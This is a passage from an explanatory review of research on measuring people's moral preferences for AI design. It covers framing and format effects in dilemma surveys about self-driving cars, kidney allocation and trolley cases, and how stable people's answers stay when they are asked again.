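Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, asked participants to imagine being the passenger of a self-driving car, a pedestrian in the street or an observer, and to choose whom the car should kill. Some had five seconds to answer, and the rest had at least 30.

In the first online study, Americans judged a single crash with one passenger and one pedestrian. In a laboratory study, 128 people in Denmark judged 28 crashes from each of the three positions. The crashes varied in how many people were involved, whether any were children and whether the pedestrians were crossing on red. The table shows how often participants chose to kill pedestrians.

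| Imagined position | Online, 5 seconds | Online, 30 seconds | Laboratory, 5 seconds | Laboratory, 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 17.5% | 28.7% | 32.1% | 43.1% |
| Observer | 23.8% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 49.6% |
| Passenger | 23.1% | 42.2% | 54.9% | 57.9% |

People favoured whoever they imagined being, but the effect was modest online, where most participants let the passenger die even when they imagined being the passenger. In the laboratory study, the group that most participants saved depended on the position they imagined being in. Those participants answered from all three positions in turn, so they may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. They also always began as observers, so their answers in that position may partly reflect a lack of practice.

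Participants in a hurry spared pedestrians more often, as in the 2021 survey with a 15-second limit. The online figures probably exaggerate this effect. The survey software couldn't enforce the time limits, so the researchers removed everyone in the five-second group who took longer than seven seconds, and everyone in the 30-second group who took less. This excluded about a quarter of the participants, so the table partly compares quick deciders with slow ones. In the laboratory, where the software enforced the limits and nobody was excluded, the difference was still about 11 points for pedestrians and observers, but only 3 points for passengers, compared with 19 online.

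Frank and colleagues conclude that time to think makes people more utilitarian, that is, more concerned with the number of lives saved. Their best evidence comes from a crash in which the car could kill one pedestrian or two passengers. Among participants who imagined being the pedestrian, 4.3% of those in a hurry chose to kill the pedestrian, compared with 60.0% of those who were not. The difference is large, but the groups had about 50 people each. When each option killed one person, slower answers could not be more utilitarian. They were closer to an even split, which may mean that people who thought for longer saw less reason to prefer one victim over the other.

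According to Frank and colleagues, Bonnefon and colleagues found that people approve of self-driving cars that minimize total deaths but would rather buy another kind. Approving of a car and wanting to buy it are different judgments, so this gap is not a framing effect. Someone can consistently want a rule that binds all cars and still prefer an exemption for their own, just as people can support a tax they would be glad not to pay. Both answers may be stable. The designer has to decide whether to ask people as citizens or as customers, and customers are unlikely to represent pedestrians' interests.

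Asking people to answer as observers does not guarantee neutral answers either. Across the six online studies, observers' answers did not differ significantly from passengers' but did differ from pedestrians'. Frank and colleagues suggest that this is because most participants often travelled by car.

### Is there a stable preference to measure?

Some philosophers, including Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, think framing effects undermine moral judgments. Suppose someone accepts a programme that saves 200 of 600 people and rejects one under which 400 of them die. If no morally relevant fact differs, at least one of these judgments must be wrong, even if nobody can tell which. A way of judging that often produces such contradictions is unreliable, so people should not trust its results without independent support. Sinnott-Armstrong uses this argument against moral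 intuitionism, the view that some moral judgments need no supporting argument.

A designer who wants to configure a system by people's values needs answers that are the respondents' own, even if they aren't true. But if a person's answer changes with the wording of the question, the designer has no obvious reason to treat either answer as that person's preference. One would expect wording to have this effect if, as Fischhoff and colleagues proposed, people build specific preferences from whatever cues are at hand.

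The usual reply is that most people's moral judgments do not change with the framing. Demaree-Cotton (2016) concluded from a meta-analysis that about 80% of moral intuitions stay the same when the frame changes. The philosopher Joshua May argued that framing affects a minority of moral judgments, and only in small ways. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, disputed May's estimates and added that even effects of that size would be a problem.

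Part of the disagreement is about how to calculate the share of people who switched. Demaree-Cotton's figure is the difference between the percentages of two groups who chose a given option, which gives only the minimum share. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, this minimum is 50%. But some students might have switched in the unexpected direction, choosing the gamble for lives saved and the sure result for deaths. They would cancel out others in the totals, so the true share could be as high as 94%.

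Researchers can count the people who change their answer with the wording only by giving both wordings to the same people, which just 19 of the 109 articles in the 2021 meta-analysis did. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants saw one disaster problem in each wording. Among those who saw the lives-saved wording first, about 39% chose the gamble, and the published odds ratios imply that about 60% did so in the next problem, which described deaths. Among those who saw the deaths wording first, the share fell from about 82% to about 59%. At least a fifth of each group must therefore have changed their answer. This is compatible with the claim that most people do not switch, but it is a large minority for people with graduate degrees who had just answered a nearly identical question.

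Defenders of moral judgment also point out that the average effect is modest. Wording is therefore unlikely to overturn a near-consensus, but it could decide many of the cases that people find hard. In the kidney survey by Boerstler and colleagues, 52.9% of answers to the difficult pair favoured patient A. If a change of wording had an effect of 0.50 against A, that share would fall to about 31%, and even the corrected effect of 0.22 would reduce it to 43%. In the easy pair, where 99.2% of answers favoured A, the larger effect would still leave 98%. McDonald and colleagues make the related point that an error rate that is acceptable in a harmless hypothetical case may be unacceptable where mistakes have serious consequences.

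The most interesting reply is that some frames carry information, so people who respond to them differently are not contradicting themselves. David Mandel argues that respondents read "200 people will be saved" as "*at least* 200" and "400 people will die" as "*at least* 400". On that reading, the sure programme really is better in the first version than in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman object that the wording should then have the same effect in the second problem, but about 60% of participants chose the gamble there whichever wording it used. This is evidence against Mandel's explanation, but it is not decisive, because participants may have wanted to stay consistent with their first answer.

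Other cases fit the information account better. "Steal", unlike "give", implies that the money already belongs to the other person. Earlier questions can also bring up a relevant consideration. Americans in a 1950 study were more willing to let communist reporters into the United States if they had first said whether communist countries should admit American ones, and Klein and colleagues found the same pattern with present-day countries. The first question reminds people of a principle of equal treatment that many of them accept, so the answer they give after it may be the better one.

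Respondents can also infer things from a scenario that researchers didn't intend. When Frank and colleagues moved the passenger in the picture from the front seat to the back, the share of participants taking the passenger's perspective who chose to kill the pedestrian rose from 18.4% to 44.9%. The car drove itself in both versions, but the researchers think that people held a passenger in the "driver's" seat responsible. If so, the answers were reasonable given a mistaken belief about the case, but they would still mislead a designer who took them as a judgment about passengers in general.

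### What reduces the effects

Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half their participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long over the trolley cases as the others, but wording and order affected their answers no less.

When people saw both wordings, one after the other, the wording made almost no difference to their answers to the second problem. They may have settled on a compromise between their first answer and the one the new wording encouraged, rather than found their real preference. The researchers had no independent measure of that preference to compare the answers with.

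Putting both wordings into a single question is simpler, but the result is not necessarily halfway between the two. When one of Gaines's versions stated both how many people each option would save and how many would die, more respondents chose the sure option than in either of the other versions, and both differences were statistically significant. Balanced wording is still a sensible default because it gives respondents all the figures, but it can't be treated as a neutral baseline for measuring bias in the other versions.

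Random order doesn't remove the effect from each person's answers, but it stops the effect from favouring one case across the whole group. If half the respondents see Switch first, its average rating will be about 3.7, between the two groups' averages. This is adequate for comparing cases but doesn't help estimate one person's weights, because that person saw the cases in only one order. Order may matter less in a long series of similar pairs. Frank and colleagues shuffled the 28 crashes in their laboratory study and found that a crash's position in the sequence made no difference. Capraro and Vanzo also found that the order of the two options had no effect.

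A designer can test wording the same way, by giving half the respondents a version about patients who will live and the other half a version about patients who will die. If both halves prefer patient A, the wording did not decide the outcome. If they prefer different patients, averaging the results would produce a weight that neither half's answers support. It would be better to go back to some of the respondents, show them both versions and ask which answer they stand by.

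## Experiments on stories, tables and pictures

Turning a table into a story usually changes much more than a framing experiment, which alters only a few words of the question. It puts the rows into sentences, can add details, as the earlier story about two kidney patients did, and encourages readers to picture the people involved. Any of these changes could alter the answers, and researchers have mostly studied them in separate experiments. Some experiments put the same facts into prose, some replaced an abstract problem with a real setting, and some made the scene more vivid with animation or virtual reality.

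### The same facts in prose

A narrative format presents a case as connected prose about people and events. *Tell Me a Story* (Morrell, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) tested this format in a choice experiment about antibiotic prescriptions with 1,608 adults from the British public. Everyone answered 12 questions in which seven attributes varied, including the severity of symptoms and the likelihood of complications. The researchers randomly assigned 802 people to see this information in a table and 806 to read the same information in a short paragraph that told a patient's story.

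The groups given the two formats did not differ significantly in how long they took, how many gave up, or how difficult they found the questions. Neither group took more shortcuts, such as rushing, giving the same answer every time or typing nonsense into the text boxes.

Their choices differed slightly. Separate models for the two groups fitted the data better than a single model, so the groups differed in their preferences, in how consistently they answered, or both. The weight of three of the seven attributes depended on the format. If the researchers ran one independent test per attribute, chance would produce three or more such results in fewer than 1% of surveys, so at least some of these differences are probably real. They were small and did not change the survey's main conclusions, but like a modest framing effect, they could still decide a close case such as the difficult kidney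 pair.

When Morrell and colleagues showed people both formats, 58% preferred the table. *A Comparison of Narrative and Table Formats for Presenting Hypothetical Health States* (Schünemann, Ståhl and colleagues, 2004) reports two earlier randomised studies of people with digestive or lung disease. About three quarters preferred the table, and the format made no difference to how they rated three described states of health or their own. Because participants gave ratings rather than making choices, the studies add little about trade-offs, but they are evidence against the idea that people need a story to understand what an illness is like. A table probably makes it easier to find a particular fact and compare it with another.

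Morrell and colleagues warn that the effect may be stronger among people whom online choice experiments tend to miss, such as those with less education. A table may put some of them off taking part. Dropout counts wouldn't reveal this, because they don't include people who never joined a survey panel.

### Icons and animated introductions

Replacing words with pictures seems to matter more than replacing a table with prose. Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues (2015), in *Words or graphics to present a Discrete Choice Experiment*, asked the parents of 959 newborns about vaccination against rotavirus, which causes diarrhoea in infants. Parents made the same nine choices twice, once with the attribute levels in words and once in graphics. The two formats produced different weights and predictions of how many parents would accept the vaccine. Parents preferred the words, and those who saw the words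 first answered more consistently.

*The Influence of Choice Task Layout on the Outcomes of a Discrete Choice Experiment* (2013), an earlier report on the study, found that cost to the parents was the most important attribute in both versions and the frequency of severe side effects the least important, but the importance of the other three differed between versions. Only 13% of parents answered consistently on all nine choices, and 51% were inconsistent on more than two. Some of them would surely have changed an answer even if they had seen the same version twice, and without a group that did so, nobody can say how many of the changes were due to the graphics.

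Graphics do not always change the results. In an Australian survey on damage to land and water, researchers gave some respondents numbers alone and others a version with icons drawn to scale. Preferences did not differ significantly between the two versions. The effect of a picture probably depends on whether it accompanies the text or replaces it. An icon whose size matches a quantity adds little to the number beside it, but people have to work out what a drawing means when it replaces the words.

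Animation can also explain the topic before the choices begin. In *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2020), 300 members of the public answered questions about a new way of choosing drugs for rheumatoid arthritis. Beforehand, 142 of them watched an animated story about Alex, a green stick figure without age or gender who develops the disease. The other 158 read the same information as plain text. Both groups then answered identical choice questions.

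The animation made people's answers less random but did not change their preferences. The weights of people who had read the text were about 20% smaller, a sign of more random answers, but the trade-off rates did not differ significantly. However, of the 28 people who left the survey during the introduction, 23 had been assigned the animation. If those who left were less patient than those who stayed, their departure could explain part of the improvement.

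A larger trial found a smaller benefit. Wright, Vass and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Different Modes of Information Provision on Preferences*, asked 1,000 British adults about a blood test that screens newborns for rare diseases. An animation reduced the randomness of their answers by 9% compared with a leaflet. The trade-offs were again almost the same. Both groups considered each extra percentage point of false alarms, up to 5%, about as bad as waiting another 6.7 days for the result.

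People spent a median of 52 seconds on the leaflet and more than six minutes on the animation, so the benefit may have come from the extra time rather than the moving pictures. Among people with vocational qualifications, answers were more random after the animation, but there were too few of them to draw a firm conclusion. Wright and colleagues also cite a trial about ovarian cancer treatment in which a video improved people's comprehension scores without making their choices any less random. An animated introduction therefore looks safe for a survey on a complicated subject, but it is an expensive way to make answers slightly less random, and recruiting more people may be cheaper.

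### A real setting for an abstract question

In all these experiments, the researchers tried to keep the facts the same. But researchers also have to decide how much of a setting to describe. Many keep their questions abstract so that respondents judge a principle rather than the details of one case. In *Public preferences to trade-off gains in total health for health equality*, Comerford, Tufte-Hewett and Bridger (2023) tested how this abstraction affects answers about inequality.

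The 495 respondents in Britain and the United States each made five choices between health programmes that would lengthen lives. Programme A was always one option, and the alternative became steadily worse for the poor.

| Programme | Years gained by the richest fifth | Years gained by the poorest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| B | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| C | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| D | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| E | 1.3 | 1.3 |
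| F | 1.3 | 1.1 |

(The paper gives the last figure as 1.1 years in one place and 1.2 in another.)

Someone who wants the largest total gain will choose B over A, but A over D. Someone who cares only about the poor will choose both B and D over A. F is worse than A for both groups. Its only advantage is that the gap in life expectancy between rich and poor grows by 0.2 years instead of 0.4. Economists call choosing such an option levelling down, and it is surprisingly common. Comerford and colleagues cite a Spanish survey in which 558 of 973 people would rather give two extra years of life to the poorer group alone than to both groups.

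About half the respondents read about an unnamed health programme, as in most earlier surveys. The others read an introduction describing how Utah had rationed scarce COVID-19 medication, and were then told that the programmes would distribute this medication. The researchers ran the survey in March 2022, when both countries were recording tens of thousands of new cases a day. 36.2% of respondents levelled down in the abstract version, compared with 26.4% in the COVID-19 version. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 50.

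Age, sex, income, education and nationality did not predict levelling down. Neither did a scale meant to identify people with "sacred values", which they refuse to trade against anything else, although the scale was not very reliable. Most people who levelled down contradicted themselves, for example by choosing A over B and then C over A, although C gives the poor less than B does. About 30% of respondents gave contradictory answers like these, and 63.9% of them levelled down, compared with 17.5% of those whose answers were consistent.

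Comerford and colleagues conclude, convincingly, that levelling down is at least partly a sign of confusion. Respondents could also choose to toss a coin, and the researchers classify a coin toss between A and F as levelling down. If the 63.9% includes coin tosses, it is close to the two thirds expected from respondents picking one of the three answers at random.

They also believe that a real setting reduces the confusion, and they cite a well-known logic puzzle that most people find hard with letters and numbers but easy when they have to work out who in a bar is drinking under age. This part of the explanation is weaker, because if the COVID-19 setting had made the task clearer, respondents should also have contradicted themselves less often, and they didn't. Levelling down was also less common in the COVID-19 version among the people who gave consistent answers.

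The setting may have changed what people thought was at stake. The introduction to the COVID-19 version said that treatments were extremely scarce and that people's income predicted their risk of dying. Those facts could make giving up years of life seem worse, even to someone who had understood the abstract question, although Comerford and colleagues regard the two versions as identical in every way that matters. Naming bowel cancer screening also reduced levelling down in an earlier experiment, so the effect is not limited to the pandemic, but that experiment does not show which details are responsible.

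Some people probably prefer to level down. More than a quarter of respondents still did so in the COVID-19 version, and those who believed that the rich outlived the poor by a wider margin were more likely to hold this view consistently. A designer who removed all such answers as mistakes would discard a minority opinion as well as confused answers.

It is better to ask people about a specific drug if the system will ration only that drug. A system that must handle many kinds of cases requires answers from several settings, because one vivid example may not be typical. Similarly, Carroll and colleagues found that people ranked AI principles differently for medicine, banking and education.

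### From drawings to animations

In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of showing people traffic scenes with a self-driving car. One group of 103 people saw plain black-and-white drawings, and another group of 101 saw colour 3D animations of the same scenes. Both groups also read a description. Some scenes were dangerous, with someone likely to get hurt, for example because the brakes had failed. In the others, the car only had to make a decision such as how to position itself between two people on opposite pavements.

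Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how relevant ten considerations were to the car's decision, rather than choosing whom it should save. The table gives the average ratings for four of the considerations.

| | Low danger, drawings | Low danger, animations | High danger, drawings | High danger, animations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 3.58 | 3.77 | 4.54 | 4.63 |
| Vulnerability | 3.28 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 3.67 |
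| Pedestrian's moral responsibility | 2.92 | 3.23 | 3.12 | 3.55 |
| Damage to the car | 3.81 | 3.11 | 2.01 | 2.34 |

(Elsewhere in the paper some averages differ. For vulnerability in the low-danger scenes, the text gives 3.19 for drawings and 3.31 for animations.)

Gros and colleagues conclude that the animations made people more utilitarian, meaning more concerned with minimising harm. The lower rating for damage to the car in the low-danger scenes fits this conclusion. But in the dangerous scenes that rating was higher with animations, though not significantly. Most of the other ratings were higher too, including those for people's social status, which has little to do with minimising harm. People who saw the animations may simply have considered more things relevant. Nobody had to trade one consideration against another, so we cannot tell from the ratings whether anyone's priorities changed.

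The groups may also have differed from the start, because the researchers tested them about a year apart instead of assigning people at random. Both were mostly students, but 32 people in the animation group had a master's degree, compared with 15 in the other group.

The animations also showed things the drawings did not, such as how fast the car was moving and how far away the pedestrians were. This seems to have changed how dangerous the scenes looked. Viewers of the drawings correctly identified low-danger scenes 60% of the time, compared with 50% for viewers of the animations. People who think a pedestrian is about to be hit will care more about injuries and less about scratched paint than people who think the pedestrian is safe, even if both groups have the same values.

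Animation didn't help much with finding missing attributes either. Eight people in each group suggested relevant new ones, such as damage to the surroundings. People who watched the animations were more likely to think the scenes were relevant to decisions about self-driving cars (75% against 62%) and that the list of considerations was complete (65 of 101 people against 52 of 103). It is hard to tell whether the animations improved understanding or were just more persuasive.

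### Pushing a man in virtual reality

In virtual reality, participants can act in a scene instead of judging it from outside. *Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016) compares what people say about the footbridge dilemma with what they do in a virtual reality simulation of it. The dilemma is a version of the Push case in which the person to be pushed is a large man on a bridge.

Of 20 people who read about this dilemma, four said that pushing the man was morally acceptable and two said they would do it. Of 20 others who faced it in virtual reality, with a headset and joystick, 14 pushed him. In a second study with 62 people, 10% of the readers endorsed pushing, while 63.3% of those in virtual reality pushed. The groups were small, but gaps this large are very unlikely to occur by chance in both studies.

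Vividness is only one possible explanation, because the two versions differed in several other ways. In the simulation, a voice told participants that they could save the people by pushing the man, then added, "If you're going to push him, do it now, but it is your choice." The people on the track shouted for help. In the first study, participants in the simulation had also just completed a practice task in which they had to push an object, while readers read the dilemma along with nine others. Some of those in the headset may have pushed the man because they thought they were expected to.

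Francis and colleagues treat the push as a moral action and suggest that action and judgment are separate things to study. Participants' heart rates rose more in the simulated dilemma than in the practice task or among the readers. But participants knew that nobody would die. Some may have pushed the man to see what would happen, although people who played more video games were no more likely to push. A designer who wants to know what rule people would accept for a machine would learn more from their judgments than from their actions, since people can regret or disapprove of what they do under pressure.

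*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers. The table combines Francis and colleagues' results with other comparisons from the review. The trolley dilemma corresponds to the Switch case. The percentages show how many people sacrificed one person to save five, or approved of doing so.

| Dilemma | Participants | Text | Virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | 40, who did both | 76% | 95% |
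| Trolley | 60 | 76.7% | 82% |
| Footbridge | 107 | 30.8% | 43% |
| Footbridge | 82 | 18.2% | 52.6% |
| Footbridge (Francis and colleagues, first study) | 40 | 20% | 70% |
| Footbridge (Francis and colleagues, second study) | 62 | 10% | 63.3% |

The difference goes in the same direction in every row but ranges from about 5 to 53 percentage points. The gaps in the second and third rows could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. Some later studies are not independent evidence. For example, *Simulating Moral Actions*, which tested a version with touch feedback, compared its new participants with the groups from Francis and colleagues' second study.

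The evidence on driving dilemmas is more relevant to AI, and the format seems to matter less in them. Pucci and Gagliardi describe two experiments, with 85 and 93 participants, that compared a headset with an ordinary screen and a realistic scene with text. Neither change had much effect. People mostly tried to minimise total harm, and they tended to save the young over the old and women over men. Time pressure had a larger effect, making them less utilitarian. The format may matter less for driving because turning a steering wheel is much the same act in a headset and on a screen, whereas readers of the footbridge dilemma may imagine a physical struggle that a joystick does not involve.

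### One victim with a name

A common explanation for why stories might change people's answers is the identifiable-victim effect, in which readers feel more for a person than for a number. In the best-known demonstration, *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid people $5 to fill in a questionnaire and then invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38. Those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14. A third group read both and gave $1.43, so the statistics seem to have weakened the effect of Rokia's story.

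Later research has made the effect look much smaller. Lee and Feeley (2016) pooled 41 results in a meta-analysis, *The Identifiable Victim Effect*, and found an average correlation of 0.05 between describing an identifiable victim and people's willingness to help. If half of all participants were willing to help, that would mean roughly 52% of those who read about an identifiable victim and 48% of the rest. The effect was stronger in some conditions, such as when the victim was a single poor child shown in a photograph. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated two of the 2007 experiments with about 1,000 people and found no effect.

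The donations in the replication were hypothetical, so it doesn't show whether a story can persuade people to give real money. But the replication may be the more relevant of the two studies for surveys of moral preferences, because their questions are usually hypothetical too.

The effect also concerns a different choice from the one in most moral surveys. Small and colleagues compared a named child with anonymous statistics, while a kidney survey describes two individuals. If a story gives both patients a name and a family, sympathy for one may offset sympathy for the other. Uneven detail is a greater risk, as in the earlier kidney story, where A had an elderly father while B only hoped to return to work. A designer can reduce this risk by giving both patients the same amount of incidental detail and randomly varying which patient gets which name and sex, so that those details favour neither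 patient on average.

### A storytelling pilot for chatbots

In *CrowdKing*, Petrov, Lu and Beekman (2025) tried to use stories to elicit values for language models. The three students at Delft University of Technology suspected that ranking chatbot replies is too simple to capture what people value. They designed a survey in which each participant answered one fairness question in each of four formats.

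The first question was plain, such as whether 100 portions of food for a group of 40 people and a group of 20 should be split 70 to 30 or 50 to 50. In the second, the participant ruled an imaginary kingdom called Dhair and might have to divide the harvest between a city struck by illness and farmers who needed grain for sowing. In the third, participants answered a plain question and explained their choice in writing. The fourth combined a story with a written explanation and added the option of a compromise. An imaginary kingdom is useful because people have no existing loyalties there, and the written reasons could show which parts of a story had influenced them.

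Eight people completed the survey. On the plain question, seven chose the answer the researchers had labelled "proportional". On the story question, five chose the "equal" answer and one chose the "proportional" answer, while a software error destroyed the other two responses. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the story increased participants' empathy, but they call their findings preliminary and acknowledge that differences between the scenarios may have influenced the answers.

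The results cannot support any conclusion about storytelling, and a larger sample alone would not have fixed this, because the story was about a different problem from the plain question. In the harvest story, the "equal" answer gave the farmers 40% of the grain, which is not an equal share. Participants had read that giving the farmers less might cause a famine, so they may have chosen this answer out of prudence. All eight participants also chose the "equal" answer to the third question, which asked for reasons but had no story.

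The design would work if the researchers wrote the food question itself as a story, with the same groups and the same two answers, and randomly assigned people to the story or the plain version. It would also need far more participants. Comerford and colleagues had about 250 people per version, and their ten-point difference was not far above the smallest difference they could reliably detect.

Until someone runs such an experiment, designers of AI systems have to rely on evidence from other fields. Surveys about antibiotics and states of health found that a table and a paragraph lead to much the same answers, and the evidence on abstract and real settings comes from questions about who should live longer. The experiments with self-driving cars compared pictures and simulations, not tables and stories. The results of the health surveys probably apply to kidney allocation, because its attributes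 are also things like years and risks, which fit easily into a table.

A table could describe a chatbot's reply to a distressed user as "empathy: high, directness: low", but few people could judge the reply without knowing what the user had written and what the chatbot had answered. The survey designer has to invent that conversation, which will add facts that weren't in the table. The designer could write several conversations that involve the same conflict and randomly assign each respondent to one. If most people want a direct answer when the user has written a bad poem, but a gentle one when the user has lost a job, no single weight for directness will represent their views.

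## Asking the same people again

Most experiments on wording and format compare different groups of people, so they can't show whether someone who chose patient A on Monday would choose A again on Thursday when shown the same table and question. To find out, researchers have to ask the same people again. If many answers change between sessions, a designer who surveys people only once may base a system that runs for years on answers that reflected a passing mood.

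### Ten sessions in two weeks

Boerstler and colleagues questioned the same people in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 choices about which of two patients should get a kidney. Six of the pairs came up every time, and only the order of presentation changed. Some of the repeated pairs were controversial, like the one in which one patient would gain more years of life but the other had waited longer, while almost everyone agreed on others.

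In the second of the two studies, which used more complicated cases, participants gave their most frequent answer about 99% of the time for uncontroversial pairs and about 86% for controversial ones. Across both studies, people departed from their usual answer to controversial pairs 10 to 18% of the time. Some people almost never changed their answers while others often did, with a standard deviation of 14 to 15 percentage points.

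The 86% makes people look more consistent than they are, because whichever patient a person picks more often counts as their usual answer. Someone who chose by tossing a coin ten times would score about 62% on average. Any two surveys of the same person would also disagree more than 14% of the time. Either survey could record the person's less usual answer, so the chance that the two answers differ is 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24%.

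The samples were small. 82 people answered the controversial pair described earlier. A later paper, which shares five of its seven authors with this one, reports participant pools of fewer than 50, perhaps because many people did not finish.

### Four hundred people and eight attributes

In that later paper, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues invited people to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Each session again had 60 choices. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, so anyone who completed all five answered each of these pairs ten times. To make the repeated pairs harder to recognise, the researchers shuffled the rows and varied which patient was on the left.

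The patients differed on eight attributes, which conflicted more in some of the repeated pairs than in others. The table shows three of the six pairs, with patient A's level before the slash and patient B's after it.

| | Few trade-offs | More trade-offs | Most trade-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child dependents | 0 / 2 | 0 / 3 | 2 / 4 |
| Years of life gained | 15 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 15 |
| Years on the waiting list | 1 / 7 | 5 / 5 | 9 / 7 |
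| Weekly hours of work expected afterwards | 20 / 30 | 20 / 20 | 40 / 30 |
| Alcoholic drinks a day before diagnosis | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Past violent crimes | 2 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 |
| Body weight | morbidly obese / normal | obese / normal | normal / underweight |
| Chance of rejecting the kidney | 10% / 3% | 5% / 5% | 2% / 1% |

In the left-hand pair, only the years of life gained favour A. In the middle pair, two attributes favour each patient and four are equal. In the right-hand pair, four attributes favour each patient. Participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair, and were most consistent when a pair involved few trade-offs.

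These figures describe 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. About a thousand others started the study, and only 132 people provided data for all five sessions. People who drop out or fail attention checks probably answer less carefully than the rest, so the true rate of change among online volunteers may be higher.

### Two measures of stability

Keswani and colleagues measured response stability, which concerns one pair at a time:

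response stability = times the person chose their usual answer / times they saw the pair

If a participant sees the middle pair ten times and chooses B eight times, B is the usual answer and response stability is 8/10, or 0.8.

The researchers also wanted to know whether the rule behind the answers had changed. For each session, they fitted a logit model to the participant's 60 choices. They then applied the models from two sessions to 10,000 random pairs of patients and counted how often the predictions matched. Model stability corrects this count for agreement by luck:

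model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose Monday's answers give the weights used earlier, 0.06 per year of life and 0.4 per child, and Thursday's give 0.03 and 0.4. If A would gain ten more years than B, and B has one more child than A, Monday's model scores A higher (0.6 against 0.4) and Thursday's scores B higher (0.3 against 0.4). If the two models agree on 8,500 of the 10,000 pairs, and would agree on half of them by chance, model stability is (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.7.

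A low score can reflect estimation error rather than a change in someone's values. Sixty answers are few for estimating eight weights, so two sessions would produce somewhat different models even for a person whose values stayed fixed. But this error should not grow with the time between sessions, and model stability did fall as the gap grew, with a statistically reliable but very weak correlation of −0.12. Some people's rules probably changed over those days, though most of the variation in model stability had other causes.

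### Which answers change

People changed their answers more often when a choice was hard for them. Keswani and colleagues used each participant's answers to the other pairs to estimate a utility for both patients in a repeated pair. They considered a pair harder when the two utilities were closer. Response stability fell by about 4 percentage points for each unit the gap narrowed.

Participants who relied on more attributes were also less stable. According to the researchers' regression, someone who weighs two attributes equally would be about 8 points less stable than someone who uses only one. Longer response times were associated with more changes, and Boerstler and colleagues had also linked changes to both response time and difficulty.

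Keswani and colleagues take these patterns as evidence that the changes are not just random noise. The slow responses are evidence against carelessness, since careless people tend to answer quickly. The link with difficulty is weaker evidence, because the logit formula predicts more changed answers when patients are closely matched, even if a person's weights stay the same. Many answers may therefore have changed without any change in what the person values.

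### Simpler rules and wavering ones

To look for different kinds of change, Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median on both measures. Of the 404, 147 were above the median on both and 153 were below it on both. Another 49 had stable answers but changing models, and 55 had the reverse.

Over the sessions, people with steady answers tended to base their choices more and more on whichever attribute mattered most to them. For example, a participant who began by weighing years of life, children and waiting time might end up deciding almost entirely by years of life.

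The 55 people with steady models showed no such trend. They kept using many attributes in much the same way, though their answers to the repeated pairs still varied.

The 153 people who were unsteady on both measures seemed to use the most attributes and to change their weights most. They also answered faster than the 55, which suggests less deliberation. But random clicking can make a rule look complicated, because no attribute stands out in the model. The researchers report that this group's total change in weights rose strongly from session to session (a correlation of 0.74), but this was a running total, which can't fall. The score used to sort people by model stability was also a sum over sessions, so unless the researchers adjusted for this, people who completed only three sessions would have been more likely to count as unsteady.

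So the simplifying trend is the better supported of the two findings. It is much less clear whether the least consistent participants were rethinking their values or answering at random.

### The cost to prediction

Unstable answers make it harder to model what someone wants. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate neural network on each person's choices, using a version of the Bradley-Terry model. The networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for those who were steady on both. The gap was only 5 points for GPT-2, a small language model they fine-tuned on everyone's answers together, but GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks in every group.

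Some of these errors are unavoidable. If a person gives their usual answer to a pair 80% of the time, even a perfect description of their values will fail to predict the other 20% of their answers. Such errors matter little to a designer who wants to know which patient the person generally favours.

Errors that increase with time are more troubling, because random slips would make errors common from the start but wouldn't make them increase. The researchers trained networks on a single session and tested them on later ones. For people who were unsteady on both measures, the networks' error rate rose with the number of choices since training in three of four tests, and the fourth result was just short of statistical significance. The rise is better evidence of real change than the number of changed answers, but it doesn't show whether people had learned something or grown tired of the survey.

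### Sacrificial dilemmas a week later

Kidney choices do not seem unusually unstable. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, the same six dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart. On a seven-point scale with "neither" in the middle, participants rated whether the agent should kill one person to save five. The researchers changed the characters' names the second time to make the cases harder to recognise.

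The ratings from the two weeks correlated at 0.66, the same figure Helzer and colleagues found in an earlier study. About half the ratings changed. On average, 14% (8% to 20%, depending on the dilemma) moved from one side of the scale to the other, and another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint, so about a quarter of verdicts differed. This is close to the 24% implied by Boerstler and colleagues' result for controversial pairs, although the kidney survey had no middle answer.

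The reversals were spread across many participants, with 54% reversing at least one verdict and most of those reversing only one or two. Removing a few unreliable respondents would therefore not eliminate most of the reversals.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong then tested whether people had changed their minds for reasons. They expected a reasoned change to last, so they asked the same questions a third time, again about a week later, and analysed the answers of 241 people. Those who had reversed a verdict between the first two rounds had almost five times the odds of reversing one again. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind, and these people accounted for about a fifth of the reversals. Scores on questionnaires about open-mindedness and reflective thinking hardly predicted who would change.

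This suggests that most reversals came from people who had no settled view, but it does not rule out learning. Between the second and third rounds the correlation rose to 0.74, which may have happened because some people were making up their minds or because less committed participants had left.

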